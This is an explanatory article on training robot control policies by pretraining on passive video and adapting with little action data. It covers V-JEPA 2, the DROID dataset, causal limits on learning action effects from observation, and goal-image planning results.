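# Pretraining on Passive Video and Transferring It to Robot Control with Little Action Data

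## What does it mean to learn from watching and then control a robot?

Learning from passive video is an approach to robot learning that trains a neural network in two stages. The network first trains on passive video, which is footage of people, objects and machines that shows what happened but doesn't record the commands or forces that caused it. It then trains on a much smaller amount of action data, meaning robot recordings that pair each observation with the robot's command or measured motion. The first stage is meant to teach the network general regularities (a pushed cup slides, a full one may spill), so that the second only has to teach it the effects of one particular robot's commands. The best-known example is Meta's V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which trained on more than one million hours of internet video in the first stage and under 62 hours of robot recordings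 in the second.

### Basic terms

Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup of coffee across a table to someone. If it slightly misjudges the amount of liquid or the friction of the table, it may push too high on the cup and tip it over. Finn and Levine (2016) use this example in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* to show how easily a small error spoils a push.

The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the positions and speeds of the gripper and the cup, the weight of the coffee, and the roughness of the table. A robot can't access the state directly and gets only observations, which here are camera images and perhaps readings from its own joints. An image of an opaque cup, for example, doesn't show how full the cup is. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) base their survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*,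 on this gap between state and observations, and treat any video as a partial and lossy projection of a hidden, changing world.

An action is what the robot does at one time step, and researchers encode it in different ways. Finn and Levine's robots received a target pose for the gripper. Assran and colleagues computed each action from the recordings as seven numbers, which give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening from one frame to the next. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, written π(action | observation). It often also takes an instruction, such as "push the cup to the left". Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a network pretrained on images and text and learn to output robot actions.

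Embodiment means the physical form of the body that acts, including its joints, gripper or hands, and cameras. A person who pushes the same cup has five fingers and sees from head height, so their embodiment differs from the arm's.

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations or states. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. The team requires a useful world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention. An ordinary video generator does not meet this requirement because it takes no robot action as input.

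### Three functions

Most of the methods in this field combine three functions, which look alike on paper and need different data.

- An action-free predictor, p(next observation | past observations). The input is a few frames of the gripper near the cup, and the output is a distribution over the frames that may follow. In some of these futures the gripper advances and the cup slides. In others the gripper withdraws and the cup stays where it is.
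- An action-conditioned predictor, p(next observation | past observations, action). The input now includes a command, say "move five centimetres left". Futures in which the gripper withdraws drop out, and what remains uncertain is the behaviour of the cup.
- An inverse dynamics model, p(action | observation before, observation after). The input is a pair of images, one with the cup at its starting place and one with the cup five centimetres further left. The output is the gripper motion that led from the one to the other.

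Only the action-free predictor can train on passive video alone, since the other two need examples with the action filled in. Elementary probability connects it to the action-conditioned predictor:

p(next | past) = Σ p(next | past, action) × p(action | past), summed over all possible actions.

The second factor describes the habits of the people in the footage. If they nearly always pick cups up by the handle, a good action-free predictor will forecast a hand closing on the handle, but it may be of little use for predicting what happens when a cup is pushed from the side. Choosing an action requires knowing the first factor separately, and passive video provides only the sum.

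With a little action data, a robot can use the functions in two ways. It can run the action-conditioned predictor on many candidate commands and choose the one whose predicted image shows the cup nearest its target. Or it can start from a predicted video in which the cup reaches the target, and use the inverse dynamics model to infer the motions that would produce each step.

### Why robot recordings are scarce

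Other kinds of machine learning can use nearly free text and images from the web, but robot learning has no equivalent source because nobody uploads the motor commands. To record them, someone has to buy a robot arm, carry it to a kitchen, operate it by hand, keep it from breaking things and reset the scene after every attempt. In *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which robots are too limited to gather varied data safely on their own, and stay limited because they lack that data. Simulation avoids the hardware, but its physics is imperfect and someone still has to build enough different scenes.

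McCarthy and colleagues argue that video and robot recordings can each supply part of what a robot needs to learn a task. Suppose the robot recordings contain most of the elementary movements, such as grasps, pushes and lifts, but no example of making coffee. Internet video shows thousands of people making coffee. Together the two collections contain most of what the task requires, and a suitable method might combine them. The argument assumes that the robot's body works roughly like a human one and that the videos cover the task. They concede that neither assumption always holds, and factory work is an obvious gap in the videos.

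Robot data has also become less scarce for well-funded developers. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, put the training data of π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, at about 10,000 hours of robot operation and that of a later model, LingBot-VLA, at about 20,000. These are large datasets for robotics, but they amount to only one or two per cent of the video used to train V-JEPA 2.

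### The DROID dataset

Several experiments in this field use the same public collection of action data, *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024). Over twelve months, fifty people at 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe collected 76,000 successful demonstrations, or 350 hours, in 564 scenes across 52 buildings. The project used 18 robots, so the average was fewer than 20 hours per robot, which suggests how slow the work is. The release also includes roughly 16,000 attempts that the operators marked as unsuccessful.

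Every site used the same equipment. The robot was a Franka Panda, a widely used research arm with seven joints, fitted with a two-finger gripper and mounted on a wheeled desk. An operator steered the arm by moving the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset, a practice called teleoperation. Two cameras on tripods and a third on the arm's wrist filmed the scene while the system logged actions 15 times a second. For each episode, the software randomly picked a task from a list the operator had written for that scene, so that operators would not choose mostly easy ones. It also occasionally prompted them to shift the base, move a camera, change the lighting, or add and remove objects. After about 20 minutes of recording, the operator usually moved to another scene.

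The variety seems to help. On the project's website, Khazatsky and colleagues report that adding DROID to a policy's training data raised success rates by 22 percentage points over the next best option in familiar conditions, and by 17 points with distracting or unfamiliar objects. But all the data comes from one type of arm, which matters for any claim about transfer to other robots.

### Three routes from video to control

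One route is to plan with a world model, as V-JEPA 2 does. Researchers pretrain the model on passive video, then use action data to make its predictions depend on actions. They control the robot with model predictive control (MPC), in which the robot's software predicts the results of many action sequences, executes the start of the best one, and plans again from the new observation.

Another approach is to generate a video of the task and derive the actions from it. A separate inverse dynamics model can derive the actions, or one network can produce the video and actions together. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents one such network, DreamZero, a "world action model" (WAM) built at NVIDIA on a pretrained video generator.

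A network can also learn to infer latent actions from video without any action labels. These are codes that summarise what changed between two frames. They replace the missing commands during pretraining, and a small decoder, trained on action data, later translates them into real commands.

*From Video to Control* (2026) instead sorts methods by how explicit the link between video and control is. This puts most WAMs in one family and methods that first generate a visible target, such as an image of the cup at its destination, in another. Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues still find the same arrangement in nearly all of these methods, in which video shapes an internal representation of how scenes change and a smaller amount of robot data connects that representation to commands.

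### History: visual foresight

The idea of choosing actions by imagining their results is much older than the use of internet video. The Shanghai team traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their heads. In robotics, *Unsupervised Learning for Physical Interaction through Video Prediction* (2016), by Chelsea Finn, Ian Goodfellow and Sergey Levine, presented a network that predicted several video frames of a robot pushing objects, given the robot's upcoming actions.

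Finn and Levine then used such a network to control a real arm. Ten robots first made 50,000 pushes with random commands in bins of household objects. To set a task, a user marked a pixel on an object and the place where that pixel should end up. The planner sampled 40 action sequences and used the network to estimate how likely each was to bring the pixel to its goal. It kept the ten best, sampled new sequences around them, and repeated this for four rounds. During the push, it replanned about every 200 milliseconds, predicting about 800 milliseconds ahead.

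With objects not seen in training, the marked pixels started an average of 5.1 pixels from their goals and ended 2.5 pixels away, in images 64 pixels wide. Driving the gripper towards the goal with constant correction left them 3.2 pixels away, so the gain was modest, and results varied widely between trials. Some failures happened because the arm passed in front of a can and the tracker mistook the arm for the can. Others came from the physics of pushing. For example, the robot pushed an empty bottle too near its centre of mass, and the bottle slid instead of turning.

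The training data that Finn and Levine called "unlabeled" had no human annotations, but every image came with the robot's command, so it was all action data. Later work added a first stage of training on video without commands.

### What "zero-shot" and "success" mean

Papers in this field often report that a robot did something "zero-shot". McCarthy and colleagues define this as using a pretrained model in the target setting without further training there. The term doesn't specify what is new about the setting, which could be at least four things. The place may be new, as when the arm pushes a familiar cup in a kitchen absent from the training data. The object may be new, such as a tall glass instead of a cup. The task may be new, such as turning the cup upside down after training only on pushes. Or the robot itself may be new, with a different arm or gripper.

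These differ greatly in difficulty, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) describe measuring generalisation as the "Wild West of modern robotics" because each group picks its own tests. Their taxonomy has 22 kinds of change, including new scenes, objects, action verbs and robot bodies.

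Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 zero-shot in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, its robot training data. The arms were Frankas, the same type as in DROID, so the result does not show transfer to a new kind of robot. Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero in new places with new objects, and on some tasks that its robot data did not contain. Before testing it on a different robot, they gave it 30 minutes of recordings from that robot, so the transfer to the new robot was few-shot.

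Even the meaning of "new task" varies between papers. For their main robot, Ye and colleagues define a task by the motion and the type of object, so folding socks is new to a model that has only folded shirts. Khazatsky and colleagues count tasks in DROID by verb, so both would count as the same task, folding.

Scores also need careful reading, because success rate counts only finished tasks, while task progress gives partial credit for completed stages, such as reaching a cup and moving it halfway. On 20 tasks with verbs absent from DROID, DreamZero averaged 49% task progress and finished 22.5% of its attempts. The two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, scored 33% and 31% on progress but 7.5% and 12.5% on success, so their order depends on the measure. With two attempts per task, those success rates correspond to three and five finished attempts out of 40, too few to rank the two models. Ye and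 colleagues also noticed that the pretrained VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. This can earn partial credit on a task the robot never really attempted.

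## What can video without actions not tell a robot?

From passive video, a model can learn how often a door opens, but often not whether pushing it makes any difference. A predictor trained without actions learns only how likely each outcome is, averaged over the actions people take. That average depends on both what each action does and how often people choose it, and many combinations of the two give the same average. In general, the effects of actions are therefore non-identifiable from passive video, meaning that even unlimited video would leave several values possible, although there are exceptions that matter for robots.

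### One video, several explanations

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a video of a television whose channel changes from time to time. The television may be broken and switching by itself, or somebody outside the frame may be using a remote control. Both would produce the same footage.

The same thing happens with numbers. Suppose a camera films a closed door but not the people behind it, and the door opens in 70% of the clips. At least three accounts fit:

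| Account | People push | Opens if pushed | Opens if not pushed | Clips in which it opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing works | 70% of the time | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| The door opens by chance | 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Something in between | 50% of the time | 90% | 50% | 70% |

A robot trying to open the door needs the third column. Pushing will open the door every time if pushing works, but only 70% of the time if the door opens by chance, which is no better than standing still. A million more clips would make the estimate of 70% more precise, but all three accounts would still fit the footage. Schur proves that this holds in general for video from a single behaviour policy, meaning one fixed rule by which the people in the footage choose their actions.

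A larger network doesn't help either, because a predictor that takes no action as input has to make the same forecast for pushing and for not pushing. If a door always opens when pushed and never otherwise, and a tester pushes it half the time, the predictor's best forecast is a 50% chance of "open" each time, even though the action determines the result. Yu (2026) proves in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* that the unavoidable loss equals the mutual information between action and outcome, which is one bit here. If the door opens by chance regardless of the action, this loss is zero.

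Real footage usually shows more than this, since the pushing hand is often in the picture. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) gives conditions under which a network can recover the actions, though not their names, from pairs of frames without labels. The current frame and the action must fully determine the next frame, and small changes in the first frame must cause only small changes in the second. Different actions must have visibly different effects. Each action must occur over an unbroken range of situations, and any two actions must have some situations in common.

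The proof assumes that the current frame and the action together determine the next frame, which rules out a door that opens by chance. Under this assumption, if the same image can lead to both an open and a closed door, the actions must have differed. The assumption fails when something out of view affects the result, such as a latch on the far side of the door. The proof also fails if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, because the next frame is then predictable without the action, and the network can assign one meaningless code to everything. Skilled people doing routine tasks may come fairly close to this.

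### Recorded actions can mislead too

Adding the commands to the video doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a door is unlocked half the time, and the demonstrator can see the lock but the video doesn't show it. The demonstrator pushes only when the door is unlocked, so every push in the recordings opens the door, and P(open | push) = 1. A robot that can't see the lock and pushes whenever it has to get through will succeed half the time.

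Judea Pearl's do() notation separates these two numbers. P(open | do(push)), which is 0.5 here, is the probability that the door opens if somebody makes the push happen, regardless of the circumstances that normally lead to it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes the distinction as the difference between seeing and doing. Choosing an action requires answering a question about doing, such as whether a car will avoid an accident if it brakes hard.

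The lock is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome. In half of the recordings somebody pushes the door and it opens, and in the other half nobody pushes and it stays closed. A door with no lock that opens whenever somebody pushes it could have produced the same recordings. Yu proves, for a very similar pair of worlds, that no method can tell them apart from the record alone, even though the record contains both actions.

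Sometimes the error is dangerous. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that learns from human drivers who have a wider field of view than its camera. The drivers brake when they notice someone waiting to cross, but the camera only sees the person afterwards, when they step in front of the car. Braking comes just before a pedestrian appears in the recordings, so a naive model might wrongly learn that never braking prevents collisions.

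Confounding can also reverse the ranking of two actions. Gasse and colleagues describe a door with two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B when it is green. A colour-blind learner should press A, which works 60% of the time, while B works 40% of the time. The learner watches a demonstrator who can see the light but makes mistakes, pressing A in 90% of the red cases and 40% of the green ones. The door therefore opens after 77% of the recorded presses of A and 80% of those of B. The worse button looks better in the recordings because the demonstrator presses B mostly when the light is green.

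### When recorded actions are enough

Yu lists three conditions under which the recorded frequencies equal the effects of choosing an action:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome of an action is the outcome the same action would have if the robot chose it. This fails if the log uses the word "push" for both a gentle nudge and a hard shove.
- Exchangeability: among cases with the same recorded history, the choice of action is unrelated to how each action would turn out. The demonstrator who looks at the lock violates this condition.
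- Positivity: in every situation the robot may face, the demonstrators had some chance of taking every action the robot may consider.

If all three conditions hold, P(next | history, action) = P(next | history, do(action)), and a world model trained on the recordings can predict the results of the actions the robot chooses.

Hidden information causes confounding, and so violates exchangeability, only if it also influences the action, as Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) point out in *WhatIf*. If the demonstrator can't see the lock either, half of the recorded pushes fail, and the recordings give the correct success probability, 0.5. This supports the old practice of collecting data with random commands, as Finn and Levine did. Random commands can't depend on anything the camera misses, and they cover the whole range from which the software draws. A human operator standing beside the robot, however,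 may well react to a latch or a sound that the recordings don't contain.

Researchers who build world models for planning don't always check these conditions. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), for example, assumes them at the outset so that it can treat its model's prediction for a recorded action as the effect of choosing that action. Such assumptions are normal in a mathematical set-up, but whether they are justified depends on who collected the data and what they could see.

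Positivity is the hardest condition to meet in practice. Yu considers demonstrators who always choose the same action, which scores 1/2. An alternative they never try scores 1 in one possible world and 0 in another, so the recordings are identical in both. A learner that takes the alternative with probability p loses (1 − p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second, so it can't guarantee a loss below 1/4. A planner that searches for the best predicted result may pick such an untried action.

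Even a record of the hidden factor may not be enough. Suppose the log of the locked door also includes the state of the lock. The effect of choosing to push is then the average of two success rates, one for unlocked doors and one for locked ones. But nobody ever pushed a locked door, so the data can't provide the rate for locked doors. People can infer it from what they know about locks, but a learner would have to get that knowledge from outside the data.

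Yu also applies the distinction to world action models. If such a model samples a future and then the action that goes with it, perfect training on unlimited data would make it reproduce the demonstrators' own mix of actions, which is also the target of plain imitation. To improve on the demonstrators, the robot's software has to fix each candidate action, predict its result and compare the results, which is sound only if the three conditions hold. Yu's proof doesn't rule out large practical gains from predicting video, since real training data are limited and future frames may help a network learn more from them.

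### Forces, mass and friction

Some quantities that matter in manipulation never appear directly in an image. For example, a video might show a hand pushing a cup along a level table so that the cup speeds up by one metre per second every second. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, this takes a push of about 1.2 newtons for a 300-gram cup and about 2.4 newtons for a 600-gram cup, but the footage is the same. When the hand lets go, both cups slow down at the same rate, because friction is proportional to weight. A viewer who knows the scale and frame rate can therefore calculate the friction coefficient from the video, but not the mass.

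Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics*, call mass, friction and gravity "visually unobservable" quantities, which cannot be determined from a single time step. Their network estimates them from motion over several frames, which improved its answers to questions about what would have happened if the scene had started differently. The motion of two colliding cups, for example, reveals the ratio of their masses but not the mass of either.

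A learner needs to know a force to calculate the mass itself. A robot has an advantage because it has a record of its own commands and perhaps readings from its joints. Yang and colleagues design their model to infer mass, friction and compliance (how far an object gives way under pressure) from how an object moves and responds to a known push. In their example, the robot then uses these estimates to plan its next attempt.

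Footage of people also contains nothing about the robot's motors. A person can lift a full pot at arm's length, but the same movement may exceed the torque limit of a robot's shoulder joint. The manufacturer can supply that limit, so the robot doesn't have to learn it from data. But whether lifting a particular pot exceeds the limit depends on the pot's weight, which the video doesn't show.

### What watching does teach

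Passive video can still contain a lot about dynamics. If nobody acts on a scene, the sum over actions has only one term, and the action-free predictor learns the dynamics themselves. A cup that has left someone's hand falls in the same way whatever that person intended. The same goes for a ball that rolls across the floor, or one that disappears behind a box and comes out on the other side. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues more generally that prediction from observations alone can capture temporal regularities, interactions between objects and some physical structure.

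In much of manipulation, objects move without further input from the robot, as when a cup slides, tips or spills after a push. A model that has learned this from video needs action data mainly to learn how commands move the gripper and what happens at the moment of contact. This is a good reason to expect a small set of robot recordings to help a great deal, at least for ordinary objects that behave the way their appearance suggests.

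Some footage even reveals the effects of actions. *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents* (2020) gives the example of a broom that falls over, hits a light switch and turns on the light. An observer can learn from this that pressing the switch would turn on the light. The inference works because the broom's fall, unlike the behavior of the demonstrator at the locked door, doesn't depend on any information about the lamp, so the event resembles a small random experiment. The observer must also assume that the switch works the same way whether a broom or a finger presses it. Nobody knows how much internet video shows accidents this informative, but surely far more of it shows people acting deliberately.

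### What narrows the possibilities

One remedy is to film people who behave differently from one another. If the television changes channel equally often for every viewer, the set is probably faulty. If the viewers all have the same kind of set but the rate differs between them, their choices must affect how often the channel changes.

Schur turns this into a theorem. For each demonstrator e, the video gives

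p(next | now, e) = Σ p(next | now, action) × p(action | now, e), summed over all actions.

The first factor, the dynamics, is the same for all demonstrators, while the second, each person's habits, varies. If the demonstrators differ enough, both factors are identifiable, except for the names of the actions. The method picks the solution in which the actions' effects are as close together as the data allow. The proof assumes that each clip is labeled with its demonstrator, that the number of possible actions is known, and that there are at least as many demonstrators as actions. It also assumes that a demonstrator's identity affects the next frame only through the action.

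"Differ enough" is a demanding condition. With two actions, it requires one demonstrator who always pushes in a given situation and another who never does. Suppose instead that the door opens only when pushed, and always then, and that one person pushes 90% of the time and another 20%. The door then opens in 90% of the first person's clips and 20% of the second's, which rules out pure chance. But the method would understate the effect, estimating that pushing raises the chance of opening from 20% to 90% when it really raises it from 0% to 100%.

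Internet video also fits the assumption about identity poorly, because different people open different doors. A person whose door sticks will seem to push less often. Schur proposes a training procedure based on the theorem but does not test it, so how well it works on real footage is unknown.

Once the analysis has separated two kinds of behaviour, a few action labels are enough to name them, showing which is the push. For the same names to hold in every situation, Schur also needs the dynamics to vary smoothly and the situations to form one connected range. Otherwise a code might mean "left" in one kitchen and "right" in another, and each kitchen would need its own labels. But labels don't remove confounding. A thousand labelled pushes from the demonstrator who can see the lock would still suggest that pushing always works.

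The robot's own trials directly address confounding and untried actions because the robot decides when to act. In Yu's example with the untried alternative, a single trial reveals which world the robot is in and reduces its loss to zero. Real outcomes are noisier, so a robot needs more trials, and some may break things.

Observation can reduce the number of trials a learner needs. In the two-button example, Gasse and colleagues show that the confounded record still limits what the true effects can be. The demonstrator pressed A and opened the door in 54% of all cases, and pressed B in 30%. A might have failed or succeeded in all of that 30%, so its true success rate lies between 54% and 84%. By the same reasoning, B's lies between 24% and 94%. If the learner tries each button ten times and, by bad luck, each works five times, its estimate for both is 50%. That is below A's lower limit, so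 the learner raises its estimate for A to 54% and correctly prefers A.

Gasse and colleagues tested a method based on this idea on two simulated toy problems, using 512 observed examples and a varying number of the learner's own trials. The method needed fewer trials than a learner without the observations, and fewer than one that simply pooled the two kinds of data. Both problems had only a handful of states, so they were much simpler than learning from camera images of a kitchen.

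A robot may also be able to learn how to experiment from the experience of others. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that agents trained only to imitate experts could work out causal links that never appeared in their training data, as long as they could intervene when tested. They also applied the experts' experimental strategies to new sets of variables. Those agents learned from recordings that included the experts' actions, so the result doesn't show that video without actions would teach the same skill.

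## How does a model trained on a million hours of video plan robot movements?

In June 2025, researchers at Meta published V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2-AC, an action-conditioned version that controls a robot arm by planning its movements. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA network predicts features rather than images. Features are lists of numbers that another network computes from an image or video.

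### Training on masked video

In the first stage, the training software hides parts of a short clip, and the network learns to predict the features of the hidden parts from the visible ones. For most of training, a clip has 16 frames at four frames per second, each 256 by 256 pixels. The software divides it into 2,048 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and removes blocks of them. Each block covers the same region in every frame, so the network can't fill the gap by copying from the previous frame.

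An encoder, E, turns each visible patch into a feature vector. A predictor, P, receives these vectors along with the positions of the hidden patches, and outputs a predicted vector for each. A second copy of the encoder, Ē, processes the complete clip and supplies the correct answers. Assran and colleagues train E and P to minimise this loss over the hidden patches:

loss = ‖ P(hidden positions, E(visible patches)) − sg(Ē(whole clip)) ‖₁

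The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. If the predicted features are (0.2, 0.9) and the correct ones are (0.5, 0.7), the distance is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

A loss like this has a useless solution, known as collapse. If the encoder gave the same numbers for every patch of every video, the predictions would always be correct and the loss would be zero, but the features would contain no information. Two measures keep training away from this solution. First, the stop-gradient, written sg, makes the training procedure treat the correct answers as fixed, so it never adjusts Ē to make them easier to predict. Second, Ē follows E slowly, because after each training step the software sets every weight in Ē to 99.925% of its old value plus 0.075% of the matching weight in E. Collapse is still mathematically possible, but E can no longer lower the loss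 directly by pulling the targets towards the predictions, and in practice this has been enough to prevent it.

The largest encoder has one billion parameters. It was trained on a collection of 22 million videos and images, with most of the hours coming from YouTube. Assran and colleagues cut the YouTube videos into 316 million scenes and kept about 115 million that resembled four existing datasets of human activity, one of them filmed in kitchens. The headline figure of a million hours describes the full collection better than the training mix, in which YouTube scenes made up only 19% of the samples. Instructional videos made up 32%, still photographs 25%, and two small collections of action videos, with fewer than 800 hours between them, 24%. At the published batch size and number of steps, the YouTube samples total less than 200,000 hours of clips.

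### Why features and not pixels

Much of the detail in a video is unpredictable and unimportant. Assran and colleagues give the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. In the coffee cup example, the cup's path across the table is fairly predictable, but the glints on the coffee are not. A network that predicts pixels has to account for both, and may use much of its capacity on the glints. When the encoder and predictor learn together, the encoder can leave out whatever the predictor can't predict.

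Some evidence suggests that predicting in feature space helps with control. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a study of planning with JEPA models, which found that predicting in feature space, combined with conditioning on actions, was key to their success. The survey also describes a study that tested how much the features of various video models reveal about actions. Training a model to predict made its features more informative about actions than training it to reconstruct the image, though a planner may not be able to use all of that information.

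Feature prediction also has a drawback, because the loss doesn't separate irrelevant details from those that are merely hard to predict. Grasping a cup depends heavily on the exact distance from the camera to its rim, but an encoder may still represent that distance poorly. V-JEPA 2 turned out to have this weakness.

### Adding the robot's actions

For the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder's weights and trained a new predictor on robot recordings. It has about 300 million parameters and replaces the first-stage predictor, which had 22 million. The encoder processes each frame of the recordings separately, as a still image, and outputs a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each.

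The predictor that the planner uses was trained entirely on robot data. Video pretraining supplies the encoder, which describes each frame as a set of features. If the encoder has learned that a released cup falls, that can help the robot only to the extent that it shaped the features, for instance by making the features of a held cup different from those of a resting one. The new predictor still has to learn how the fall appears in those features.

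The recordings come from DROID. Assran and colleagues discarded those shorter than four seconds, which left under 62 hours from about 23,000 attempts, both successful and failed. They used four-second clips at four frames per second, without task labels. They used only the camera to the left of the robot, because adding the right-hand camera made the model worse unless it received the camera's position as an input.

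Each action consists of seven numbers. Three give the change in the gripper's position, three the change in its orientation and one the change in its opening, so (0, −0.02, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) is a two-centimetre sideways movement. These numbers record how the gripper moved, not what it was commanded to do. If an operator pulls at a jammed drawer, the gripper hardly moves, and the recorded action is close to zero even if the commanded movement was large. V-JEPA 2-AC therefore learns what happens when the gripper moves five centimetres, but the planner uses it to predict what happens when the robot is told to move five centimetres. The two are nearly the same on an open table but can differ when the gripper works against a heavy or stuck object, which violates the condition Yu calls consistency.

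The predictor trains on the sum of two losses, both of them L1 distances:

- The teacher-forcing loss measures one-step predictions. Given the true features, gripper states and actions up to frame k, the predictor outputs the features of frame k + 1. The loss is the average error over the 15 transitions in a clip.
- The rollout loss measures a prediction made from another prediction. The predictor starts with frame 1, predicts frame 2, and then predicts frame 3 from its own version of frame 2. The loss compares the result with the true frame 3.

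The rollout loss prepares the model to predict several steps ahead, when its input already contains errors. A model trained only on true features may handle slightly wrong ones badly.

To inspect the predictions, Assran and colleagues trained a separate network to turn features back into images. They then gave the model the same sequence of arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed around a cup and once with it open. In the resulting images, the cup moves with the arm when the gripper is closed and stays in place when it is open. Because only the actions differ between the two sequences, this is a small test of something a predictor without action inputs can't do. Near the end of one longer prediction, the cup appears slightly lower than in the real recording.

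### One planning step

The user specifies a task with a goal image, a photograph of the scene as it should look at the end. The encoder converts it to features, z_goal. For any candidate sequence of actions, the predictor gives the features expected afterwards, and the planner measures how far these are from the goal:

energy(actions) = ‖ predicted features after the actions − z_goal ‖₁

A low energy means the predicted scene resembles the goal image. The planner searches for the actions with the lowest energy using the cross-entropy method, a repeated sampling procedure similar to the one Finn and Levine used in 2016.

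Suppose that an image had only two features, the horizontal and vertical position of the gripper in centimetres. The gripper is at (2, 5), and the goal image shows it next to a cup at (8, 3). The planner draws six random moves:

| Move | Predicted features | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (6, 6) | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| (−3, 2) | (−1, 7) | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| (5, −3) | (7, 2) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| (1, −1) | (3, 4) | 5 + 1 = 6 |
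| (7, 0) | (9, 5) | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| (−1, −4) | (1, 1) | 7 + 2 = 9 |

It keeps the best two, (5, −3) and (7, 0), and averages them to get (6, −1.5). In the next round it draws six new moves around this average, spread about as widely as the two it kept. If the best two are now (5.8, −2.1) and (6.1, −1.8), their average is (5.95, −1.95), with an energy of only 0.1. After the last round, the robot carries out the average move, takes a new picture and starts again.

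V-JEPA 2-AC works the same way on a larger scale. Each comparison involves 360,448 features. In each of ten rounds, the planner draws 800 moves and keeps the best ten, so it tests 8,000 moves for every one the robot makes. Assran and colleagues limited each move to about 13 centimetres because larger ones are rare in the training data.

The method tolerates errors because it replans after every move. In one test the correct move was ten centimetres to the side, but the energy was lowest for a move of about five centimetres in that direction. That shorter move still brings the gripper closer, and the next picture shows the remaining distance. In all three reaching tests for which Assran and colleagues plot the distance, the gripper ended less than four centimetres from its goal.

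### Why a one-step search is greedy

In these experiments the planner looked only one move ahead, about a quarter of a second of motion at the frame rate used in training. This search is greedy, meaning it picks the move that looks best immediately, even if another move would lead to a better result later.

This works when every useful move makes the scene look more like the goal image, as in reaching for a point in space. It can fail when the robot has to carry an object. Suppose the gripper is at 0 cm on a line, the cup is at −10 cm, and the goal image shows both at +10 cm. If the energy is just the sum of their distances from the goal position, it starts at 10 + 20 = 30. Moving the gripper 5 cm towards the cup raises the energy to 15 + 20 = 35, while moving it 5 cm to the right lowers it to 5 + 20 = 25. The greedy planner therefore moves the gripper to the goal position without the cup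 and stops there, with an energy of 20. To find the better solution, it would have to plan far enough ahead to predict the cup reaching the goal position.

Assran and colleagues got around this by supplying subgoals. For pick-and-place, the planner received an image of the gripper holding the object, then one of the object near its destination, and finally one of the object in place. It worked towards the first for 4 moves, the second for 10 and the third for 4, switching whether or not the robot had reached the current subgoal. Each stage is then close to a task that a greedy search can solve.

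### Results in two laboratories

In the two laboratories absent from DROID, Assran and colleagues used the same weights and a single low-resolution colour camera, and collected no training data. They ran ten trials per object for each skill in each laboratory, varying the starting positions. "Reach with object" means moving an object that the gripper already holds.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, average | Octo, average |
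|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp cup | 70% | 60% | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp box | 30% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Reach with cup | 90% | 60% | 75% | 15% |
| Reach with box | 80% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| Pick-and-place, cup | 80% | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| Pick-and-place, box | 80% | 50% | 65% | 10% |

The robot fails in different ways with the two objects. The easiest way to pick up the cup is to put one finger inside and pinch the rim, so a small positioning error makes the gripper miss. The box has more places to grip, but the fingers have to open wide enough to fit around it.

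The robot did better at pick-and-place than at grasping alone, even though pick-and-place includes a grasp. With the box, it succeeded in 65% of pick-and-place attempts and 25% of grasping attempts. The starting positions and goal images probably affect these scores as much as the difficulty of the skill does. The samples are also small. If we treat the 20 attempts to grasp the cup as independent, the 65% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%.

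Octo, the baseline in the table, is an open-source VLA pretrained on more than a million robot trajectories. Assran and colleagues trained it further on all of DROID to imitate the operators, using later frames of the same recordings as goal images. V-JEPA 2-AC clearly beat it on most tasks that involve objects, despite training on much less robot data. The size of the gap partly reflects the choice of baseline. In a later pick-and-place test reported in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), Octo failed every time, while π0.5-DROID, a newer VLA, succeeded in 68% of trials with a cup and 36% with a box. π0.5-DROID received an instruction in words and no subgoals, but it had trained on far more robot data than V-JEPA 2-AC.

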